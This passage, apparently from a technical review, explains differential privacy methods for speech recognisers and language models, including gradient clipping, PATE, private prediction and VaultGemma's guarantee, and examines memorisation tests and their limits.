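Wang and colleagues tried to stop this memorisation by clipping each recording's gradient and adding no noise. Exposure fell to around 1 bit, the level of an unlearned canary, for up to 16 copies. Clipping every gradient separately slowed training, so they also tried a cheaper version. Large training runs spread each batch over many processor cores, and every core computes the average gradient of its own few recordings anyway. Per-core clipping shortens that average, here over four recordings:

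| Model | Clipping | WER (%) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million weights | None | 4.44 | 2.50 |
| | Per recording | 4.95 | 1.74 |
| | Per core | 4.57 | 2.55 |
| 600 million weights | None | 4.00 | 2.03 |
| | Per recording | 4.09 | 0.95 |
| | Per core | 3.87 | 1.96 |

Per-core clipping protected frequent canaries slightly less well, and its protection weakens as each core handles more recordings. But it added almost no time, and the larger model became more accurate.

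That improvement held up in a later experiment by Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*. They trained the larger model three times with each method, and per-core clipping lowered average WER on the harder LibriSpeech set from 3.99% to 3.80%. In three voice-search models, clipping also improved 14 of 15 results on test sets of rare words, although it might be expected to hurt them because it limits unusual recordings most. The researchers suggest that clipping helps by limiting the influence of useless outliers such as music or very noisy recordings.

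Clipping also lowered exposure, the measure of memorisation. Without clipping, canaries with a single copy had an average exposure of 4.8 bits, and those with eight copies averaged 13.2. With per-core clipping, exposure was exactly 1.0 bit for up to four copies and averaged 1.5 for eight. The exact value is suspicious because exposures for unlearned canaries should scatter around it. The clipped model had produced empty transcripts for the fast canaries, so they all had the same error rate. Empty transcripts are desirable, but they prevented the test from detecting weaker traces of memorisation in the model's probabilities.

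Clipping without noise does not guarantee differential privacy, because no noise hides the influence each recording still has on the weights. The evidence that it limits memorisation comes only from tests with particular canaries, and Mitchell and colleagues showed on text that tests with weak canaries can miss memorisation.

### Recognisers combined with a language model

Many recognisers use a separate language model to choose between transcripts that sound alike. That model can memorise text, and its choices can be visible in the transcript. Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, planted strings of six random letters among 300 million transcripts used to train a language model with 70 million weights. They then played synthetic recordings of the strings to the combined recogniser and examined only its transcripts.

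The tested model had a WER of 20.5% on strings it had seen once in training. The comparison model, which had trained on different strings of the same form, had a WER of 24.2% on them, so the tested model made 15.5% fewer errors. With a clipping norm of 0.5, which shortened 99% of the gradients, this relative difference shrank to 3.6%. The remaining difference may be partly chance, since two unclipped models of the same size differed by about as much on these strings. WER on ordinary voice searches stayed between 6.2% and 6.3% throughout.

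Huang and colleagues also tried to identify individual training strings. They played the start of each string clearly and covered the rest with noise, so that the recogniser had to rely on its language model. If the transcript was perfect, they guessed that the string was in the training data. For strings that occurred eight times, about 80% of these guesses were correct, and the method found about half of the strings. Clipping made the attack much weaker for rare strings but had little effect for strings that occurred 16 or 32 times.

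## Adding noise to outputs instead of gradients

DP-SGD protects records by disturbing every training step. A developer can also train on private data without noise, keep the resulting models secret, and add noise only to the answers they give. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE):

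1. Split the private records into separate parts, so that each record is in exactly one part. For a user-level guarantee, keep all of one user's records together.
2. Train one model, called a teacher, on each part.
3. Show the teachers an unlabelled public example, let each of them vote for a label, and count the votes.
4. Add independent noise to each count and keep the label with the highest noisy count.
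5. Repeat this for a fixed number of public examples.
6. Train a new model, the student, on the public examples and their noisy labels.

The student never trains on private records, so its weights reveal no more about them than the noisy labels do. The developer can release it and let people use it without limit. The teachers have to stay secret because they may have memorised the records they were trained on.

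### A vote among ten teachers

Suppose ten teacher models transcribe a public recording, and nine output "fifty" while one outputs "fifteen". *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) explains that a private record can affect at most one teacher, because each is trained on a separate part of the private data. Removing the record can therefore change at most one vote, however strongly that teacher memorised it.

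The developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ votes to each count. The difference between two counts then has noise with a standard deviation of σ√2, so the chance that the leading label wins is Φ(lead / (σ√2)). With σ = 1:

| Votes | Chance that "fifty" wins | Votes if one teacher switches | Chance that "fifty" wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | Over 99.99% | 8 to 2 | Over 99.99% |
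| 6 to 4 | 92% | 5 to 5 | 50% |

When the teachers agree, the result would almost certainly be the same without the record, so it reveals very little about that record. One record can change the odds considerably when the teachers are split, and split votes are also more likely to produce a wrong label.

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, proved that each vote with Gaussian noise has a Rényi bound of α/σ² at every order α, however the teachers vote. Adding up the bounds for Q votes and choosing the best order gives

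ε = x + 2 · √(x · ln(1/δ)), where x = Q/σ²

With ten teachers, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a single label has an epsilon of 7.8. With 5,000 teachers, the developer can raise σ to 100, which is only 2% of the number of votes, and a thousand labels together then have an epsilon of 2.2. However, using more teachers leaves less training data for each.

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on images of written symbols in 150 classes. They divided 65 million private images among 5,000 teachers. In the second version below, the teachers answered only if the top count, with noise added, passed a threshold. The third version also skipped examples that the student already labelled confidently and in line with the teachers:

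| Version | Labels given | Epsilon (δ = 10⁻⁸) | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, every example | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% |
| Gaussian noise, clear majorities only | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% |
| Gaussian noise, also skipping what the student knows | 4,341 | 0.837 | 73.2% |
| Non-private baseline | – | – | 82.2% |

These epsilons depend on how strongly the teachers agreed on this dataset. Allowing for any pattern of votes would give epsilons of about 8 to 10 for the last two versions. An epsilon that depends on private votes can leak information, so Papernot and colleagues also describe how to add noise to it before publishing. This raises the epsilon by less than half.

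*Private Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Noisy Labels* (2022) notes that some labels are still wrong after the threshold is applied, and that the student learns from them.

### PATE for speech recognition

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensemble Learning*, applied the method to speech. They treated 800 hours of LibriSpeech as private and divided them among 15 teachers, about 53 hours each. The other 160 hours served as public audio without transcripts. The teachers labelled this audio, with noise added to their scores, and a student trained on the result. They tested three types of recogniser, including a transducer, which predicts the next piece of the transcript from the audio and the text so far. These are the students' word error rates (WER) on the clean test set, with a stated epsilon of 10 for the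 noisy versions:

| Recogniser | No noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer | 7.79% | 11.32% | 16.88% |
| CTC/attention | 8.22% | 11.39% | 17.98% |
| Listen, attend and spell | 8.19% | 12.49% | 18.82% |

Gaussian noise raised the transducer's error rate by 45%, and Laplace noise more than doubled it. Laplace noise produces large values more often, so it more often lifts a wrong label above the right one. Papernot and colleagues roughly estimate that a label whose lead is four times the noise scale loses about 2% of the time with Laplace noise, but only about once in ten million with Gaussian noise. The difference matters more in speech because a recogniser chooses among many labels at every step.

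Yang and colleagues report that the transducer made 26.2% to 27.5% fewer errors with PATE than with DP-SGD. But they don't give the batch size, clipping norm or noise multiplier of the DP-SGD models, and a small batch alone could explain a large gap. Liu and colleagues later reached an error rate of 4.6% on the same test set with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 10, so the 2022 DP-SGD baseline was far from the best that the method can do. Their model was much larger and had a pre-trained encoder, so the two results don't show whether PATE or DP-SGD is better.

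PATE also benefited from 160 hours of public audio from the same source as the private recordings. A developer with such audio could pay people to transcribe it, then train on it without using any private data. The study doesn't compare PATE with this approach.

The stated epsilon is even more doubtful than the baseline. At an epsilon of 10 and the study's delta of 10⁻³, the formula above gives a limit of Q = 2.2σ² votes. Labelling the roughly 47,000 utterances in the 160 hours would require a σ of about 146 votes, even if each utterance needed only one vote, and there were only 15 teachers. With σ = 3, the teachers could label about 20 utterances.

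Strong agreement could reduce the privacy loss, as it did for the written symbols, but Yang and colleagues don't report how often their teachers agreed. Agreement is harder to reach on whole utterances, since two transcripts that differ by one word count as different labels. The study describes adding noise to the scores for each short frame of audio instead. At the usual 100 frames per second, this would produce about 58 million noisy outputs, each with its own privacy loss.

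The study gives the noise a scale of 1/λ, with λ = K/(2ε) for K public samples, so a smaller epsilon would mean less noise, when it should mean more. If the scale is instead λ itself and K is the number of utterances, then at an epsilon of 10 the scale is about 2,350. Noise that large, added to probabilities between 0 and 1, would leave labels that no student could learn from. Delta is also more than 200 times 1/N, where N is the number of private utterances, and the study doesn't say whether it kept each speaker's recordings with one teacher. The word error rates therefore show that noisy labels harm a recogniser, but not how much harm to expect at an epsilon of 10.

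### Noise at generation time

In private prediction, a developer adds noise to a language model's choice of each next token as it writes. Early versions mixed the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, but needed an epsilon of about 60 to be useful, according to *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024).

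Flemings and colleagues mix in the probabilities of a public language model instead. Their method, PMixED, fine-tunes separate models on separate parts of the private data. For each token it picks some of these models at random and moves each one's probabilities towards the public model's:

Mixed probability = λ · private probability + (1 − λ) · public probability

Suppose a private model gives a drug name a probability of 40% and the public model gives it 1%. With λ = 0.1, the mixed probability is 4.9%. The program chooses the largest λ that the privacy budget allows, averages the mixed probabilities and draws a token. The method needs no separate noise because sampling is already random.

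Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, generate text without fine-tuning the model. They give a public model many prompts in parallel, each containing one private text and a request for something similar. They clip the model's scores for every possible next token to between −c and c, average the clipped scores over the prompts, and draw one token from the result. They then add this token to every prompt and repeat.

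### Why every token uses up privacy

Each token drawn in this way reveals a little about the private texts in the prompts, and the losses add up. With s private texts, a sampling temperature of τ and r tokens, Amin and colleagues' bound, in its simplest form, is

ρ = ½ · r · (c / (s · τ))²

ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ))

They got good results with s = 250, τ = 2 and c = 10. At a delta of 10⁻⁶, this gives:

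| Tokens from one group of texts | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 |

By contrast, a model trained with DP-SGD can generate any number of tokens at the same epsilon. Amin and colleagues get around the token limit by using each private text in only one group. The privacy losses from different groups don't add up, so a larger private dataset yields more synthetic text. They produced 2,500 film reviews at an epsilon of 1 and 200,000 business reviews at an epsilon of 10.

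A live service can't rely on this, because every question may draw on the same private data. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, tested PMixED with GPT-2 and about 2,000 Wikipedia articles at an epsilon of about 1. They measured how much of the accuracy gained from the private articles remained as the budget had to cover more tokens. The strict column converts epsilon to PMixED's internal Rényi budget, while the lenient one treats the two as equal, which gives PMixED a larger budget and lets the private models contribute more:

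| Tokens covered | Gain kept, lenient | Gain kept, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0% | 0.9% |

At a million tokens under the strict calculation, 98% of the tokens came from the public model alone. The comparison probably understates how well PMixED performs, since it used at most 32 private models and the original work used 80. But a larger ensemble would still have to divide a fixed budget among more tokens as their number grew.

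### A large vocabulary

PATE's noisy vote works poorly for choosing tokens because it adds noise to every possible token, and any wrong token can win if its noise is large enough. Amin and colleagues consider a model with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens that gives the right token a probability of 1 and all others 0. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 pushes the right token below 0.8 about 16% of the time. Each wrong token rises above 0.8 only about 3 times in 100,000, but across the whole vocabulary about eight do so on average at every step. The noisy vote therefore picks a wrong token at least 15% of the time and has less than a 1% chance of producing 30 tokens without an error. Sampling from clipped scores avoids this problem because it doesn't add separate noise to each token.

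Many tokens are also predictable without private data, such as the brackets and field names in a database record. Amin and colleagues compare the private prediction with a public one, adding noise to the comparison, and use the public token if the two are close. Their privacy bound therefore grows only with the number of tokens drawn from the private prediction. For structured film records generated at an epsilon of 1, using public tokens raised the share with valid formatting from 80.6% to 95.5%, and the number of records from about 94 to 893.

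### How good the synthetic text is

Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, found that averaging over unrelated texts makes the output bland. They therefore grouped similar private texts, using topics found in Wikipedia. They measured quality with MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text resemble each other on a scale from 0 to 1, and with the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic text and tested on real text:

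| Collection | Real text | ε = 10 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.87 / 93.8% | 0.69 / 85.5% | 0.69 / 84.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 / 97.5% | 0.45 / 90.6% | 0.44 / 90.4% |
| New York Times | 0.86 / 91.9% | 0.72 / 79.6% | 0.67 / 78.8% |

Quality hardly fell at the smaller epsilon, partly because those runs used 256 prompts at a time instead of 64. The stronger privacy guarantee therefore required more computation and more private texts. Much of the gap between generated and real text has causes other than privacy, since even a version with no privacy guarantee reached only 0.65 on Yelp reviews. The Yelp results also show that a classifier can do well on text that represents the original collection poorly.

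The same study replaced the average with a median, which changes little when the predictions are similar. It reports an epsilon of 2.5 for AG News text slightly better in quality than the text in the ε = 10 column. But this epsilon is calculated from the private texts and the finished output, so it is not a limit for every dataset, and nobody can know it before generating the text.

*InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) reduces the computation by clipping only the difference between the private and public scores. Because this difference is much smaller than the scores, a bound of about 1 is enough where the 2024 method needs about 8, and the groups can be an eighth of the size. On hospital discharge notes at an epsilon of 10, MAUVE reached 71% to 74% with 8 to 16 model calls per token. The same model reached 68.6% without any private notes, so the private data added only a few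 points.

### Calibrating noise to disagreement

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani propose a way to avoid PMixED's decline. They train 128 models on overlapping halves of the private data and secretly select one to answer. They add noise based on how much the models' predictions for the next token differ, and add none when all the predictions match, as happened for about 84% of tokens. The method kept 98% of the accuracy gain even over a million tokens.

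The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy. It limits what an outsider can learn about which half of the data the selected model trained on, assuming the half was chosen at random. In one test, the researchers forced every model whose half included a canary to output it. At a strict setting, the canary appeared about half the time, whether or not the selected model had memorised it. An outsider could not tell whether that model had memorised the canary, but could still read it. This method is therefore unsuitable for a developer whose main concern is memorised text.

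### Choosing where to add the noise

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide to private synthetic data, recommends fine-tuning with DP-SGD when the developer has more than about 10,000 private texts and enough computing power, because it almost always gives the best quality. The guide recommends private prediction for quick prototypes and short texts.

For very small collections, it suggests private evolution, which resembles a PATE vote. A public model writes candidate texts, and each private text counts as one vote for the candidate most similar to it. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts, and the public model rewrites the winning candidates for the next round. This can work with fewer than 1,000 private texts or an epsilon below 1, but only if the public model can already write well about the subject.

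| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will release the weights | DP-SGD or a PATE student | Private prediction protects only the outputs |
| The model must answer unlimited questions | DP-SGD or a PATE student | Further answers cost no privacy |
| No public data resembles the private data | DP-SGD | PATE needs public examples to label, and private prediction relies on a public model |
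| There are few possible labels and millions of private records | PATE | Thousands of teachers can agree despite the noise |
| The output is long text or whole transcripts | DP-SGD | Votes rarely agree on long outputs, and every token adds to the cost |
| The developer needs a few short texts quickly | Private prediction | It can produce text within minutes, without training |

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) notes that a small amount of public data can be enough for PATE. But PATE is harder to build correctly. The 2025 guide reports that many versions adapted for generating data had bugs that weakened or invalidated their privacy guarantees.

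A developer can combine these methods by generating a fixed amount of synthetic text with private prediction and training an ordinary model on it. The new model can then answer any number of questions, and its weights reveal no more about the private texts than the synthetic text does.

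## What the guarantee covers and what it does not

Sinha and McKenna state that VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted "after sampling and packing". Someone whose letter or phone number is in the training data needs all of these details to work out how well the guarantee protects them.

### VaultGemma's guarantee, term by term

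Epsilon and delta limit what anyone can learn from the model about one sequence. If a random nine-digit number occurs in only one sequence, the chance of guessing it is at most 7.5 in a billion. The limit covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it still holds after someone downloads and changes the weights.

The privacy unit is a stretch of about 750 words of English text, which can hold several short emails or only part of a long letter.

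Counting after packing leaves out how one document affects the packing of others. If the team had never collected a certain email, the documents after it might have shifted into different sequences. The training data with and without the email could then differ in many sequences, but the guarantee covers a difference of only one.

The team also drew documents from its better sources more often than from others. A document could enter the training data up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Copies of the same text on different web pages also count separately, and the limit of seven does not apply to them. Epsilon does, however, account for training on each sequence about four times.

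### The bound for repeated records

Suppose seven sequences contain the same nine-digit number. Let P₀ be the chance that someone guesses the number from a model trained on none of the copies, and Pₖ the chance when the training data contains k of them. Each added copy changes one record, so the definition of differential privacy applies at every step:

P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ

P₂ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε)

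Pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · P₀ + δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

Epsilon becomes k × ε, and delta grows exponentially. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, quotes a simpler version that rounds the new delta up to k · e^(kε) · δ. The sum above gives these limits for VaultGemma:

| Copies | Epsilon | Factor e^(kε) | New delta | Highest chance of guessing the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
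| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 in a billion |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.008 | 49% |

These limits allow a single guess. With 1,000 guesses, P₀ is 1,000 times as large, and the bound for seven copies no longer rules anything out. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give a condition that combines the number of copies, the number of guesses m and the highest acceptable risk τ (at most one half). Leaving out delta, a secret is safe if its length in bits is at least

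1.44 · k · ε + log₂(m/τ)

At an epsilon of 2, each copy of a secret reduces the guaranteed protection by 2.9 bits, a little less than one decimal digit. A nine-digit number has 29.9 bits, so it can occur in at most six sequences if the risk of someone guessing it in one try is to stay within 1 in 1,000. A longer secret can occur in more sequences, but only until the delta term becomes too large. With VaultGemma's delta, that term exceeds 1 at 13 copies, and from there the bound gives no protection to a secret of any length.

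The rule for k copies holds for every DP procedure, so it isn't based on how DP-SGD works. Ganesh calculates the guarantee for a group directly, using the fact that random sampling rarely picks all the copies for the same step. In a test with 2,000 steps and a sampling rate of 0.01, epsilon grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, even at values around 50. Under the general rule, it grew exponentially, because keeping delta at 10⁻⁶ for the whole group requires a far smaller delta, and so a larger epsilon, for each record. With a noise multiplier of 1, a widely used accounting program returned an infinite epsilon for nine copies or more. Sinha and McKenna don't report a group calculation for VaultGemma. Such a calculation could lower the limit of 1 in 820 but couldn't raise it.

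Multiplying epsilon by k also overstates how easily an attacker can tell whether the copies were in the training data. For one copy at an epsilon of 2, the attacker is right at most 88% of the time. For two copies, multiplying epsilon raises that limit to 98%, but Che and colleagues proved that the actual limit is 93% when delta is zero.

All these numbers are upper limits, and actual memorisation can be far lower. DistilGPT2, for example, completed none of its planted sentences after training with noise on 256 examples of each. Hu and colleagues showed that memorisation varies widely between models with the same guarantee.

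### Two tests of VaultGemma

In Google's own test on about a million training samples, VaultGemma reproduced none of them, exactly or approximately, whereas all the non-private Gemma models in the comparison had detectable memorisation.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for memorisation where it was most likely. They used a public benchmark of passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. In each passage, the first 50 tokens have only one continuation in the Pile, and the next 50 are neither repetitive nor already in the prompt. The benchmark also leaves out passages that seem impossible to extract. Of 15,000 passages, 14,460 remained after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens:

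| Model | Exact copy | At most 10% different | Exact copy in one of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | – |

The two results are compatible because the guarantee weakens with every copy. Suppose five web pages contain a passage and the team sampled each page seven times. The passage then occurs in 35 sequences, so its epsilon is 70, and at that level the guarantee rules out nothing. Google's sample consisted mostly of text with few copies, while every passage in the second test had many chances to enter the training data.

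Google's test found no copies in a million samples, which puts the true rate below about 3 in a million. If VaultGemma completes 7.6% of passages like those in the benchmark, such passages can make up at most about 1 in 25,000 of Google's samples. That seems low for a collection of web pages and code, where licences and notices often recur, as *Train Once, Answer All* found in another model's data. But the benchmark uses text that is unusually easy to extract, and neither test's results show how often each passage occurs in VaultGemma's data.

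Google has not published that data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check whether VaultGemma had trained on the passages. The 7.6% understates how much repeated training text the model can reproduce if some of the passages were not in its training data, and overstates its memorisation if it can complete some of them without having trained on them. The test has no control for this, such as a model that never trained on the Pile. GPT-2, which did not, completed about 6% of Carlini, Lee and colleagues' repetition-balanced sample. That sample included more predictable text, so it would be wrong to subtract 6 from 7.6, but passages that a model can complete without having trained on them could account for a large part of the result.

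At least one completion looks like real memorisation. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash (a string of 40 seemingly random characters that identifies a file), VaultGemma produced the second half. The chance of guessing those 20 characters is about 1 in 10²⁴. If the hash had occurred in only five training sequences, the guarantee would allow a correct completion less than once in two million attempts. If the guarantee is correct, the hash almost certainly occurs in more than five training sequences.

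The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more, while Llama 3.2 1B was trained on different data. VaultGemma also predicts ordinary text less well than either model, which alone would make it complete fewer predictable passages.

Diwan and colleagues also asked VaultGemma for phone numbers, addresses and emails of people with common first names. They could match details in 2 of 200 answers to a real person through a web search. They write that this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization". The prompts combined six templates with ten names, giving at most 60 different prompts. The model always chose the most likely token, so repeating a prompt gave the same answer. The model may also have paired a common name with a large employer by chance.

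### Secrets that several people share

Changing the privacy unit from a sequence to a user would cover every copy of a secret that one person wrote, but not copies that other people wrote. In Brown and colleagues' main example, Alice messages Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's in the training data, so a guarantee for Alice's data alone doesn't hide the divorce. If three people mention it, an epsilon of 2 per user weakens to an epsilon of 6 for the divorce.

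The guarantee weakens as more people learn a secret, although the secret may be just as private. Brown and colleagues mention a company credit card that more than 100 employees use, and the Panama Papers, which over 300 journalists discussed for a year before publication. They conclude that the ideal guarantee would cover each secret rather than each record or user. That would require the training program to recognise every text that alludes to the secret, whereas differential privacy is useful largely because it does not require such judgements about content.

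Some people whose information appears in training data contributed none of that data. For example, an Enron employee emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. A user-level guarantee protects her number as long as it appears in only one user's data, but she had no say in whether that email became training data.

The guarantee also allows conclusions about a person to be drawn from other people's records. In Che and colleagues' version of the bound, the starting chance P₀ includes whatever the rest of the training data reveals about the secret. Suppose all phone numbers in an office share their first six digits. The model can learn these from many records, which leaves only four digits to guess. At an epsilon of 2 per record, the guarantee hardly limits the chance of guessing one person's number once five records contain it. A model may also learn that doctors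 prescribe a certain drug for only one illness, and then infer the diagnosis of anyone who mentions taking it. Dwork and Roth would count this as legitimate learning, like learning the link between smoking and cancer, but the patient may see it as a breach of privacy.

### Data outside the guarantee

Private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with an epsilon of 0.1 and advertises the result as private. A man then types his name, and the model responds with his phone number. The company can correctly reply that the number came from GPT-2's pre-training data. GPT-2 really had memorised this man's number, which he had once posted with some technical documents. Similarly, the epsilon of JetBrains' code-completion model covers the company's private code but not the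 trillions of tokens of public code used in pre-training.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that calling such a model private misleads people, because publicly accessible text was not always meant to be public. GPT-2's training data included a private chat posted without the participants' knowledge. The label could also damage trust in differential privacy where organisations apply it to all their data, as in a census. One could object that the harm comes from the original publication, or that better explanations would solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues reply that a model spreads the information far beyond its original context, and that people already struggle to understand DP guarantees without having to distinguish two kinds of training data.

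They also question how well the accuracy of private fine-tuning carries over to truly sensitive data, because most benchmarks use fine-tuning data that closely resembles the public pre-training data. A later study got good results on medical images, which suggests that the method works more widely, but it did not compare them with results from a model trained privately from scratch. The most accurate models may also be too large to run on a phone or laptop, in which case users have to send their private text to a company's servers.

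Processing steps before training can also reveal data. A tokeniser's vocabulary consists of strings that were common in the text used to build it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2's vocabulary includes the usernames of individual Reddit users. VaultGemma's tokeniser, shared with Gemini and earlier Gemma models, was built without DP, so the guarantee doesn't cover the text used to build it. A hospital that built a tokeniser from its own records could expose unusual names. It could avoid this risk by using an existing tokeniser built from public text.

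Filters don't weaken the guarantee if they judge each record separately. For example, deleting card numbers from one email doesn't change the other emails. Filters can weaken it when one record affects what happens to others. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with image classifiers and a filter that removed near-duplicates before DP-SGD. They arranged the data so that a single picture affected whether the filter kept 256 others. The stated epsilons of 1, 1.5 and 3 were correct for DP-SGD alone, but the measured leakage of the whole system was at least 7.5, 17 and 22. Filters on a finished model's output can also leak information. If a filter blocks all word-for-word copies of training text, the blocking reveals what the training data contains.

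### Deduplication

Removing repeated text before training addresses the weakness that Diwan and colleagues tested. If a nine-digit number occurs in one sequence instead of seven, VaultGemma's bound falls from 1 in 820 to 7.5 in a billion without extra noise.

Deduplication also reduces memorisation in models trained without noise. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as one with a single copy. A model with 1.5 billion weights generated about 20 times less training text if it was trained on a large web collection from which exact duplicates of 50 tokens or more had been removed, rather than on the full collection. For sequences that occurred only once, the attacks tested could barely tell training text from text the model had made up.

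But deduplication only looks for copies, so it does not identify which text is secret. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, near-duplicates remained after exact deletion, and no such filter would connect Bob's message about the divorce with Alice's. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that the method is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records, and a memorised password may still leak even if the training data contains no duplicates.

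Combining deduplication with DP requires care, as the image experiment shows. A developer can state the guarantee for the deduplicated data, but it then doesn't cover what the deduplication itself reveals. With a user-level guarantee, the developer can safely deduplicate within each user's data, because one user's texts then can't affect which of another user's texts are removed. Copies shared between users would remain. Removing those without weakening the guarantee would require a differentially private deduplication method, whose privacy loss would have to be added to that of training.

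### User-level units

Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level privacy would be better where each piece of data clearly belongs to a user. This is true of data from phone keyboards and dictation, but not of most web pages, which often have no identifiable author.

A dataset contains far fewer users than sequences, so user-level protection also raises the model's loss at a given epsilon, as McKenna and colleagues' estimates show. If each user contributes at most k sequences, a developer can use Ganesh's calculation to derive a user-level guarantee from sequence-level training. The calculation gives a smaller epsilon than the general rule, but users with many sequences still get much weaker protection than a single sequence does.

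### Private pre-training

Training with noise from the start, as with VaultGemma, removes the unprotected pretraining that Tramèr and colleagues criticise, but it doesn't protect data added later. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports a test of four models fine-tuned on email addresses and phone numbers that each appeared between 1 and 50 times. After fine-tuning without noise, VaultGemma produced 6.3% of the secrets that appeared 20 times and 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times. Gemma 2 2B produced 88.1% of those that appeared only ten times, so VaultGemma memorised more slowly, perhaps just because it is a weaker model.

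With noise at an epsilon of 5 per example, none of the four models produced any secret, even with 50 copies in the training data. For 50 copies, the general rule gives an epsilon of 250, which is too high to set a useful limit. Clipping without noise was unreliable. At 50 copies, it left the rate at which VaultGemma produced secrets almost unchanged and raised Gemma 3 1B's rate from 61.7% to 83.3%.

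The VaultGemma result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model learned so little. On a task with three possible answers, its accuracy was 54.1% after fine-tuning without noise and 32.4% with noise, slightly below random guessing. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 73.8%. The runs with noise used the same small batches of 64 and low learning rate as the runs without it, which probably made the loss of accuracy larger than necessary.

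If a privately pre-trained model is not accurate enough, a developer can instead choose the pre-training text more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues suggest curated sources such as Wikipedia, or data whose owners have agreed to its use, but it is unclear whether such collections are large enough to train a comparable model. Brown and colleagues go further and recommend training shared models only on text that its authors meant for the public. Each person could then adapt a copy to their own messages, as long as nobody else uses that copy.
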